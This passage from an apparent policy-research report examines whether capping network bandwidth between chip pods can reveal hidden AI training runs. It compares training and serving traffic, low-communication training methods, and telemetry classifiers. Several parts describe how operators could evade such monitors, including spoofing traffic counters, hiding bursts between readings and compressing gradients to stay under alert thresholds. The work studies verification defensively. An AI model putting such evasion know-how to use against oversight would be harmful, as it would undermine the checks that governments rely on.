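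Schemes that add random padding also left the totals easy to read. Identifying one website out of 95 takes 6.57 bits of information. Features based on packet counts supplied 6.20 bits without a countermeasure, 6.02 under Interspace, and 6.35 under FRONT. The small increase under FRONT is probably an estimation error. DynaFlow reduced the figure to 4.26 bits but added far more traffic.

TrafficSliver got the best result without adding any bytes, but only against an observer who sees one of the five connections. It splits the user's traffic across them without reducing the total number of bytes sent, and someone who could watch all five could put the traffic back together.

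The older constant-rate schemes have resisted attacks better. In earlier results collected by Mathews and colleagues, also on 95 websites, the best attack reached 13.5% accuracy against BuFLO and 16.8% against Tamaraw, but these schemes added 246% and 328% to the traffic. Walkie-Talkie, which the same studies include, added only 31%. It pairs up websites and pads their bursts until both send the same sequence of packets, which should have limited an attacker to 50% accuracy. An attack that also used packet timing reached 97%, so matching the totals did not hide which site was visited while the two sites still differed in timing.

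Cui and colleagues, in their more recent survey, still describe a basic trade-off between protection and the extra traffic and delay that countermeasures cause.

### The largest member sets the price

The cost of hiding totals depends on the pages as well as the scheme. If a user pads a whole set to one total, the extra traffic as a share of the original is

s_max / s_mean − 1,

where s_max is the largest size in the set and s_mean is the average. For the pages of 200, 250 and 900 KB, the average is 450 KB and the extra traffic is 100%. For pages of 800, 850 and 900 KB, it is only 6%. The eavesdropper is left guessing among three pages in both cases.

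A single large page can greatly increase the padding a set needs. If 99 pages are 250 KB each and one is 900 KB, padding them all to 900 KB adds about 250% to their total size. If the user leaves the large page out, the other 99 already match and need no padding, but the eavesdropper will recognize the large page on every visit.

Padding adds proportionally more traffic to small pages. Mathews and colleagues found that FRONT increased total traffic by 48%, but increased the traffic of each visit by 339% on average, because large pages account for most of the bytes and get relatively little padding. Hiding totals within a set requires padding every smaller page to the size of the largest, so the overhead depends on how widely the sizes vary. An operator whose training runs send more traffic than its serving would have to pad its serving traffic to match.

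## The view that volume gives training away

Padding can only add bytes, so a web user hides a large page by enlarging the small ones. A cheating operator would likewise have to enlarge its serving traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that standard training sends about 1.5 million times as much data across a pod uplink as serving does, so the pod would have to send about 1.5 million dummy bytes for every real one. Of the web countermeasures that Cai and colleagues tested, the one with the highest overhead added about seven dummy bytes for every real one.

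Such a large gap between training and serving would also let the verifier avoid most of the difficulties of the web attacks. Web pages can be close in size and change from one visit to the next, so an eavesdropper needs a trained classifier and recent samples of every page. A verifier could set a single threshold between serving and training without any samples of the operator's traffic, and ordinary variation in serving would rarely cross it. The web research supports this view mainly by explaining why totals survive padding, since its accuracy figures are for a harder task.

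The argument has five premises, and four of them can fail:

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Padding can add bytes but never remove them | Nothing, since this is what padding means |
| The training run is too large for one pod | Bigger pods, or methods that need less computation |
| Pods that share a run must exchange far more data than tokens | Methods that synchronize rarely or compress what they send |
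| Permitted work sends little across the same boundary | Serving that moves KV caches, images or whole models between pods |
| The verifier counts everything that crosses the boundary | Hidden links, or counters that the operator can falsify |

If all five hold, the traffic of a large training run stays above that of serving, no matter what traffic the operator adds. The estimate for either training or serving traffic could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without closing the millionfold gap between them.

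A run that fits inside one pod has no such margin, because it sends almost nothing across the uplink. Google's largest pods already hold thousands of chips. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a run needs, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years and fit in a pod of 128.

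### From fixed sets of chips to limits between pods

The idea began as a proposal for chip design in a 2024 RAND report, in which Kulp and colleagues suggested selling chips in a "fixed set". As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, each chip would communicate at high speed only with a preauthorized group in its own pod, and slowly with every other chip. A buyer could then run models on the group but could not easily join many groups into a training cluster. Nvidia's H100 chips already have the fast links inside a pod, but no chip yet enforces the slower speed outside it. The paper rates chip-level restrictions as speculative but considers limits on equipment outside the chips achievable in the near term.

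Scher and Thiergart moved the limit to that outside equipment. Their main design is a network device with a physical switch between two speeds, for example 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) and 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Inspectors and security cameras would check that the switch stays in the slow position, without needing to see the model, its training data or the operator's code. The device would work with chips that operators already own, and the parties could change the limit as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible within two years.

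The drawbacks come from the same flexibility. Inspectors have to enter the data center, and a state that abandons the agreement can quickly put its old equipment back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that building the limit into chips would make it more reliable, but warns that distributed training could partly get around the limit whether or not it is built into chips.

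Some companies already limit traffic to prevent theft of model weights. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) note that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a thief needs a fast connection to copy them. Scher and Thiergart point out that preventing theft and deterring training require different limits. A limit that stretches each transfer to 10 hours may be enough to deter a training run that needs thousands of transfers, but it would hardly slow down a thief who needs only one.

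### Setting a limit for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B as an example, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100 chips per copy. They assume pods of 128 chips because large pods serve models more efficiently, although about ten chips can hold a model of this size. They try to underestimate training traffic and overestimate serving traffic, to see whether a gap remains between the two.

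For training, they assume that each pod sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average back. This is less traffic per pod than most real arrangements need. Each of the 405 billion gradients takes two bytes, and the model updates every 6.2 seconds, so the rate in each direction is

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second.

The estimate for serving starts from Meta's report that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB per second at 17 bits per token. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so a pod would send only 17 KB per second. The estimate uses the higher figure, which gives a volume gap of about 1.5 million.

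They base the limit on low-communication training, because an operator who expects a limit would use it instead of standard training. They assume that such an operator could compress the gradients by a factor of 100 and exchange them a hundredth as often. The pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a cap of 125 KB per second (1 Mb/s) in each direction, to slow even this run by a factor of about 100.

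| Traffic across one pod's uplink, in one direction | Bytes per second |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 131 GB |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB |
| Serving, reading prompts | 85 KB |
| Training text for one pod | 45 KB |
| Serving, writing answers | 17 KB |

Under this cap, a single exchange of uncompressed gradients would take about 75 days instead of a few seconds. However, the allowance for low-communication training uses up most of the gap between training and serving. The cap is about a hundredth of what the improved training method needs, but only about one and a half times what serving needs.

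The operator might also divide the model by layers, with a few layers in each pod, so that activations cross the uplinks instead of gradients. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token take up about 33 KB, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. Scher and Thiergart consider a model spread over 128 pods that suits this method better because it has only 5,000 activation values per token. The cap would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the activations by a factor of 100. Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the higher of those rates.

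The cap causes a serious problem for honest operators, because loading a model into a pod would also take 75 days. A model's weights take up as much space as its gradients. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to high speed periodically, for instance every 48 hours. But a window long enough to load a model is also long enough to exchange a set of gradients. The direction of the traffic may help the verifier distinguish the two, since loading a model sends data only into the pod, while synchronization sends it both ways.

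Scher and Thiergart present all these numbers as illustrations. They consider the adjustment for low-communication training a large source of error. They are also unsure of the serving estimate, because it assumes a chip in a pod of 128 handles as many tokens as a chip in a group of 16. If chips in larger pods are faster, serving needs more bandwidth than the table shows.

### Faster serving narrows the gap

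Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, a full set takes up about 1.34 TB. If a pod sends one set and receives another every 10 seconds, its uplink carries about 270 GB per second in total. They round this down to 100 GB, or 10¹¹ bytes, per second.

For serving, they assume a pod of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, a figure they take from published benchmarks as roughly the maximum for current hardware. At two bytes per token, the pod sends and receives about 1.4 MB per second, which they round to 10⁶ bytes. The volume gap between training and serving is then about 100,000-fold.

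That still leaves ordinary training far above serving, but the serving figure has risen. A pod of 72 chips now needs about 17 times as much bandwidth as Scher and Thiergart allowed for 128 chips. Newer chips and a model design that uses only some of the parameters for each token probably account for much of the increase. At full speed, such a pod would need 11 times the suggested cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, but their own estimate slightly exceeds the top of that range, which is 1.25 MB per second.

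The operator could compress the tokens. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is probably achievable, and at one bit the pod would need only 90 KB per second. Without compression, the verifier would have to raise the cap as serving gets faster, which would also give a hidden training run more bandwidth. A cap that starts well above the bandwidth serving needs and well below what training needs will need regular revision, even if the gap between them stays wide.

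### An experiment on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the traffic directly. Aaron Scher supervised their project, so it is not an independent test of the proposal he made with Thiergart.

The researchers rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and connected them by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, which stood in for a pod uplink. Every 15 seconds, a small program on each server recorded the bytes sent and received. The researchers compared the jobs using five-minute averages.

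The training workloads fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new text. The serving workloads ran one model that answered text prompts, one that made images and one that made five-second videos.

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training either model | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
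| Answering text prompts (Llama 2 70B) | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Making images (Stable Diffusion XL) | Bursts of about 700 KB per second |
| Making short videos (Wan2.2) | Below 1 MB per second, with long pauses |

In a separate comparison, training averaged about 1 GB per second, or 100,000 times the traffic of the text job. The researchers also tried a low-communication version of the training, which sent about a hundredth as much data in total but was still clearly distinguishable from serving.

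Scher and Thiergart worried that a cap might force operators to stop generating images, and the image and video results address this concern. One caption in the report puts image traffic at about a tenth of training traffic, but the measured rates differ by a factor of about 3,000. The bursts stayed below Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB per second but would have exceeded Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB per second. They also came from a job that received only one request every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion to requests, one image per second would exceed even the higher limit.

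The text job received requests at the same slow rate, and its traffic of 10 KB per second was less than a hundredth of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a busy pod running DeepSeek-R1. The training jobs were small too, and larger models have more gradients to exchange. Training and text serving would both produce more traffic in a real cluster, so the experiment's 100,000-fold gap matches the DeepSeek estimate partly by chance.

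How the researchers divided the jobs matters more than the size of the jobs. They spread each model they trained across all four chips, so parameters crossed the link along with gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each pod holds a complete copy of the model and exchanges only gradients. The parameters inflate the training figure somewhat, but probably too little to matter with a gap this wide.

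The text model, by contrast, fitted on a single server, so only requests, answers and background traffic needed to cross the link. The experiment shows what happens when serving stays inside a pod, but not whether commercial serving can stay there. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that companies often serve models from dozens of chips across many servers, and that they did not account for optimizations such as KV caching. A company that moves KV caches between pods could send much more traffic than their text job did.

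Finally, nobody in the experiment tried to falsify the measurements. The monitoring program ran on the operator's own servers, and the researchers describe it as trivial to spoof. An operator could change the reported numbers or send gradients through a network card the program did not monitor. The results are good evidence that ordinary training is easy to detect when the traffic counter is accurate, but they don't show how to build a counter that an operator can't falsify.

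### Taking the counter out of the operator's hands

A separate device on the link would be harder to falsify than a program on the server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, a company that prototypes verification hardware, built a bandwidth limiter in 2026. The limiter uses data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle network traffic separately from a server's main processor, to restrict the traffic of individual server trays. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success but give no measurements. The prototype suggests that ordinary hardware can enforce a limit, but a verifier would also need to know that the operator could not reprogram the device or run a cable around it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a similar device at each pod uplink.

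Counting bytes is also much easier than recording what they contain. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of each packet so that a verifier can later check what the operator sent. The company wanted to keep up with a 400 Gb/s link, but a DPU reached only about 162 Gb/s, even with its built-in encryption hardware. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but lost packets when they were smaller. A data center might need such a server for every link. A verifier who only limits volume avoids this work. A cap would also make hashing easier, because a link held to 1 Mb/s carries very few packets.

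### Other signs of training

A verifier could look for training in the chips instead of the network, for example by measuring their power draw or memory use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state, because the operator can run any code it likes and the differences between training and serving are often small. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and serving uses 20%. An operator could slow training down to match serving by using twice as many chips or taking twice as long, and a state might well accept that. By contrast, standard training would take about 1.5 million times as long if it were slowed until its gradients fitted within the estimated serving traffic.

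Scher and Thiergart list data flow between chips among the measures an operator could fake. Their work and the measurements of serving traffic inside pods suggest that network traffic is useful only at a boundary where training and serving traffic differ greatly. Scher and Thiergart propose capping traffic at that boundary instead of using a classifier for suspicious patterns, because a cap slows the exchange of gradients even if the operator disguises it perfectly.

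Earlier researchers had built accurate classifiers from chip measurements but had not tested them against people trying to hide training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the traffic between a chip and its server. None of these readings counts bytes at a pod uplink. Rahman and Tajdari took each reading once per second during 1,404 runs of training, serving and unrelated work on nine chip models, then trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training during a 30-second window.

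The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. In each of five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to recognize them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family of disguises at a time and tested the classifier on that family. On average it was 95.2% accurate against disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, and at least 99.6% accurate when the training used several chips. It detected only 43% to 87% of training by evaders who had studied its inner workings.

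These results suggest that Scher and Thiergart were too pessimistic about chip measurements, at least when the evader controls only the software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who owns the chips could send false ones, so their method needs hardware that protects the readings, signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. The largest machines in their tests had eight chips, and a cluster of thousands may behave differently.

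Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy signals may matter more as evaders learn to defeat the others. Computing gradients takes about twice as much work as making the predictions, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as serving. As in the argument about padding, an operator can waste energy while serving but can't remove the extra energy from training. However, the gap is only a factor of three, and a verifier who measures power doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. The operator can also lower the power by training more slowly, though Rahman and Tajdari argue that this would cost too much at frontier scale.

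The classifier can detect a training run that stays inside one pod, which a count at the uplink would miss. But if a verifier acted on every window, an error rate of 3.1% would produce about 310 false alarms in any half minute on a cluster of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work. The verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone, whereas standard training between pods would exceed a bandwidth limit by several orders of magnitude within seconds.

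## The view that training can be made to send far less

The estimated gap between training and serving is wide mainly because standard training exchanges a full set of gradients after every update. Training does not strictly require this. The copies of a model have to stay similar enough that combining them still improves the result, and only experiments can show how often they must synchronize to stay that similar.

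Companies have ordinary reasons to synchronize less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2023) notes that one cluster with thousands of chips is hard to build and run, and that several smaller ones may be easier to find. Methods for synchronizing less often would therefore probably improve even if nobody wanted to evade an agreement, and researchers publish most of them.

### One exchange after many steps

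DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. It divides the chips into sites, each with fast links inside and a complete copy of the model. A site could be a pod or a whole data center. Training then goes in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). It sends nothing to the other sites during this time.
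3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its accumulated change.
4. The sites average their accumulated changes.
5. A second rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

With M sites, starting parameters θ and parameters θₘ at site m after H steps, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

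The accumulated change has one value per parameter, no matter how many steps went into it, so exchanging it every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500.

The outer optimizer matters because simple averaging worked poorly in the experiments. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. Simple averaging would set it to 0.54. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. A parameter that keeps rising therefore moves faster than it would under simple averaging.

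In the main test, eight sites took a model of 150 million parameters that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training and trained it further, synchronizing every 500 steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of text and computation. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

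### Fragments, overlap and fewer bits

DiLoCo lowers total traffic but not peak traffic, because each exchange still sends a value for every parameter at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to fix this.

They divided the model into fragments of three layers and synchronized the fragments in turn, which spreads the same bytes over more, smaller exchanges. They also let each site keep training while a fragment was in transit, and merged the update when it arrived one or more steps later. This overlap reduces waiting time but not the number of bytes sent. Finally, they reduced the number of bytes by sending each value in 4 bits, though the sites still computed in 32.

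Their model of one billion parameters shows how the savings multiply. It has 24 layers, so it makes eight fragments. The first and last totals below are the ones they report for training on 25 billion tokens, and the rest follow from 100 local steps per exchange and two-byte gradients in ordinary training:

| Change, added to those above it | Bytes over the whole run | Size of one exchange |
|---|---|---|
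| Ordinary training | 441 TB | 2 GB |
| 100 local steps between exchanges | 4.4 TB | 2 GB |
| Eight fragments, sent in turn | 4.4 TB | 0.25 GB |
| Training continues during the exchange | 4.4 TB | 0.25 GB |
| 4 bits per value | 1.1 TB | 0.06 GB |

The total falls by a factor of 100 × 4 = 400. Over a 1 Gb/s link, ordinary training would take 109 hours and the improved method 0.88 hours, close to the 0.67 hours possible with an unlimited link. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.66 for the improved method and 2.67 for ordinary training. With ten times as much text, both reached 2.45.

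For Llama 3.1 405B, a 400-fold saving would cut the estimated traffic at a pod uplink from 131 GB per second to about 330 MB per second. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold saving when they chose their cap, so this is still 25 times the rate they planned for, and these three changes alone would not defeat the cap.

### Quality compared with ordinary training

The main experiments with fragments used only two sites. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested more sites and larger models in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The team divided each model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so each fragment synchronized once every 24 steps. A central program merges whatever fragments arrive in time, so a slow or broken site does not hold up the others.

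The team trained models of three sizes at eight sites and compared them with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests, and higher is better:

| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, eight sites | Images, ordinary | Images, eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
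| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are about equal. The image scores are slightly lower at every size, although the team says the two methods match. Longer training seems to close this gap. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the two-billion-parameter model trained at eight sites scored higher than the ordinary one on both text and images.

Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less from infrequent communication. When Douillard and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 4 billion parameters with 100 local steps, the small ones did slightly worse than with ordinary training, but the loss fell faster with size. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found similar results, with performance improving predictably as models, batches and amounts of text grew. If that continues, low-communication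 training would work best for the large runs that an agreement is meant to prevent. But the matched comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, and many of the same Google researchers worked on all of these papers.

Independent tests have been less favorable. The Decoupled DiLoCo team acknowledges that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found a version of DiLoCo to be worse than ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test of overlap without fragments on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another, even though the researchers had checked the details with the inventors. They concluded that the fragments are crucial to stable training. An operator probably can't expect any one saving on the list to work alone, and a secret run leaves less room for trial and error.

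### Runs between distant sites

The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites across the United States. The training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one place, while ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. A company planning ordinary training between sites would reserve extra bandwidth, but the team had not done so for this test.

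Other groups have gone further with chips scattered over the internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model of 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens at up to 14 sites, each with eight H100 chips. Each site trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then the sites spent about 8.3 minutes exchanging their changes to the model at one byte per value. They sent 200 times less data than if they had exchanged two-byte gradients at every step. The model did worse than leading models of its time, but those had trained on about ten times as much text, and nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison.

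The largest well-documented run is Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Anyone could join, so the organizers had to check each contribution before using it. A state running its own chips would not need to do this.

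The sites used SparseLoCo, an optimizer that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) also describes. After every 30 local steps, a site divides its accumulated changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for 4,096 full 32-bit values, which is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The compression is 73-fold relative to the two-byte gradients in the earlier estimates.

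The site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes. This step, called error feedback, probably explains why such heavy compression worked here when simpler versions had failed. Douillard and colleagues found that dropping values made their models noticeably worse. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, sending 4 bits per value raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%.

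Combining 30 local steps with 73-fold compression cuts what each site sends by a factor of about 2,200. A site uploads about 2 GB per round, compared with 4,320 GB for 30 ordinary exchanges. Downloads shrink much less, because each site fetches the compressed changes of all the others and averages them itself. With 20 sites, each site downloads about 37 GB per round from the other 19, about 115 times less than in ordinary training. A verifier who counts both directions would see mostly downloads, which grow with the number of sites.

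Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the sizes above. At the reported link speeds of 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down, the upload would take over two minutes and the downloads about ten minutes. Some links may have been faster, or part of the transfer may have happened outside the 70 seconds.

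The finished model performed about as well as older models of similar size from ordinary clusters:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in training text and methods as well as in how their chips communicated. The table shows that heavy compression did not ruin a model of this size, but not whether an ordinary run on the same text would have done better.

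The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record. It announced in March 2026 that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1 Gb/s links, with 357 times better communication efficiency than standard methods. The claim comes from a press release, and the company promised to publish weights and benchmark results only from a new training run it was starting. Parameter count is also a poor measure of how much training a model received, so Covenant-72B is the better evidence for now.

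Even that run was small by the standards of large companies. At full participation, its sites processed about 186,000 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than five times as large, at about 2.6 million tokens per second, so Meta's run did about 80 times as much computation per second.

### What the operator gives up

Adding sites brings diminishing returns. In the 2023 experiments, going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times as much text and computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This is because the sites work in parallel. Each new site adds a batch of text to every step, which makes the average change more accurate but does not give the model more steps. A single site that used the text of eight sites in sequence reached 14.72, better than DiLoCo's 15.02 with eight sites, but took eight times as long. Ordinary training with larger batches has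 the same problem and scored 15.30.

The changes also become harder to combine. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that changes from different sites point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. If M changes of equal length are at right angles to each other, their average is only 1/√M as long, or a quarter as long for 16 sites. Decoupled DiLoCo compensates by averaging the lengths and directions separately. This correction raised the image-test score of a model trained at 16 sites from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 the same model reached with eight sites. Text scores hardly changed between 8 and 16 sites, and according to the paper, larger models and longer training should reduce the drop in image scores.

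Every site must also hold the full training state. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer keeps three values per parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages of its gradients. At four bytes each, that is 12 bytes per parameter. DiLoCo adds the parameters from the start of the round and the outer optimizer's momentum, for a total of 20 bytes, or about 66% more. Streaming needs these extra values for only one fragment at a time, so it can leave the rest in the server's ordinary memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the chips then need only about 2% more memory.

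At 12 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4.9 TB, which would fill 61 chips with 80 GB of memory each, before counting activations. A pod of 128 such chips could hold it, but a pod of about ten, just large enough to serve the model, could not. Pod size therefore matters to an operator using DiLoCo as well as to one who hopes to fit the whole run inside one pod.

### Spreading one copy over many sites

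An operator with small pods could use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that each site holds the training state for only a few layers. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for slow, unreliable links. It sends work through temporary, randomly chosen chains of machines and rebalances them when a machine fails. The paper reports training a one-billion-parameter model on inexpensive T4 chips with links under 200 Mb/s. The model shares parameters between layers and would have about 13 billion if each layer had its own.

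But activations and their gradients then have to cross between sites for every token. A model like Covenant-72B passes 8,192 activation values per token between layers, or about 16 KB at two bytes each. A site that processed the same batch, about 393,000 tokens per step, would send 6.4 GB of activations forward, and the next site would send 6.4 GB of gradients back. Over 30 steps, a site in the middle of the chain would send about 390 GB, compared with the 2 GB that a SparseLoCo site uploads. The sites also can't postpone these exchanges, because each one needs the previous site's output before it can start on a batch.

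Larger models suit pipelines better. If a model's layers become twice as wide, each token has twice as many activations but needs about four times as much arithmetic per layer. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, and it means that a slow link wastes less of the chips' time as models grow. But it doesn't reduce the number of bytes sent. Pipelines solve the memory problem but give up most of DiLoCo's traffic savings, so they help an operator who lacks large pods more than one who faces a strict byte limit.

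### DiLoCo under a traffic monitor

In their July 2026 experiment, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B on their two servers, first in the standard way and then with DiLoCo, with an exchange only every 500 steps. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was quiet most of the time, but each exchange produced a spike of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second. This was 150 to 200 times their monitor's alert threshold of 1 MB per second, so the monitor flagged the run.

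This was the most basic form of DiLoCo, without fragments or compression. The total fell by less than the 500-fold cut in exchanges would suggest, perhaps because the run used more bits per value or lasted for more steps. Spikes are the easiest part to remove, since sending the model in fragments spreads the traffic out. The standard run sent 10 TB at about 2 GB per second, which takes roughly 80 minutes. If the DiLoCo run lasted as long, an even flow would have been about 20 MB per second, so smoothing alone would have left it at 20 times the alert threshold.

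Compression could change the result. At SparseLoCo's 14 bits per kept value, an exchange for a model of 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 GB to about 220 MB. Lidin and colleagues cite an earlier SparseLoCo run of that size in which sites with eight H200 chips exchanged updates about every 4.7 minutes. With two such sites, each would send about 2.8 GB per hour, or 0.8 MB per second if spread evenly, which is below the threshold for the speed alert.

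This traffic would still set off Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second alert, for more than 2 GB in an hour. They note that an operator could hide bursts between the monitor's 15-second readings until the hourly total revealed the traffic. But synchronizing every 60 steps instead of every 30 would reduce that total to about 1.4 GB. Nobody has tested how much quality would be lost by doing this with so much compression.

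A small model is also the easiest case for the operator. The same compressed exchange would take about 11 GB for Llama 3.1 405B, more than five times the hourly allowance, so getting an 8-billion-parameter run past the monitor would not show that a large run could get past it too. Catching this run also does not show that the monitor would catch a better-designed attempt, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips and a deliberately simple method of evasion. They say they do not know whether a dangerous training run could get by with much less traffic.

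## The view that permitted and forbidden traffic overlap

A third view is that serving and training can now produce similar volumes of traffic. Many companies serve models in ways that can send far more than tokens between pods, while some kinds of training send almost nothing between them. The other two views, that volume gives training away and that training can be done with little traffic, both assume that serving sends little more than tokens. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold low enough to catch every cheating operator will also flag some honest ones.

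### KV caches that leave the pod

Some operators use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, because reading needs fast arithmetic and writing needs fast memory. The KV cache must then move between the groups before each answer can start. *ARK* (2026) reports that Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot, works this way at production scale. The split is also central to two newer serving frameworks, Nvidia's Dynamo and llm-d.

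For Llama 3.1 70B, the KV cache takes up 320 KiB (about 328 KB) per token (Yoon and Yu, 2026, *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*), while two bytes are enough to identify the token itself. Sending the cache instead of the token therefore multiplies the traffic by about 160,000, more than the estimated 100,000-fold gap between training and serving.

A group of chips produces cache data at a rate equal to the size of a prompt's cache divided by the time it takes to read the prompt. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured this rate for six models on groups of eight H200 chips. The last column below scales their results for 32,000-token prompts to a pod of 128 chips that does nothing but read prompts and sends every cache out:

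| Model | Layers whose cache keeps growing with the text | Measured on 8 chips | Scaled to 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | All | 59.9 Gb/s | 120 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | All | 33.4 Gb/s | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 in 4 | 8.3 Gb/s | 17 GB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1 in 6 | 4.7 Gb/s | 9 GB/s |
| Kimi Linear | 1 in 4 | 3.9 Gb/s | 8 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 in 8 | 2.6 Gb/s | 5 GB/s |

Scher and Thiergart estimated that standard training of Llama 3.1 405B on a pod of the same size would send 131 GB per second in each direction. A pod reading prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send almost as much. The newer hybrid models send less because most of their layers keep a state of limited size, however long the text is. Standard training would send 8 to 25 times as much as they do. But low-communication training, at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 13.1 MB per second, would send about 1/400 as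 much as even Ring-2.5-1T.

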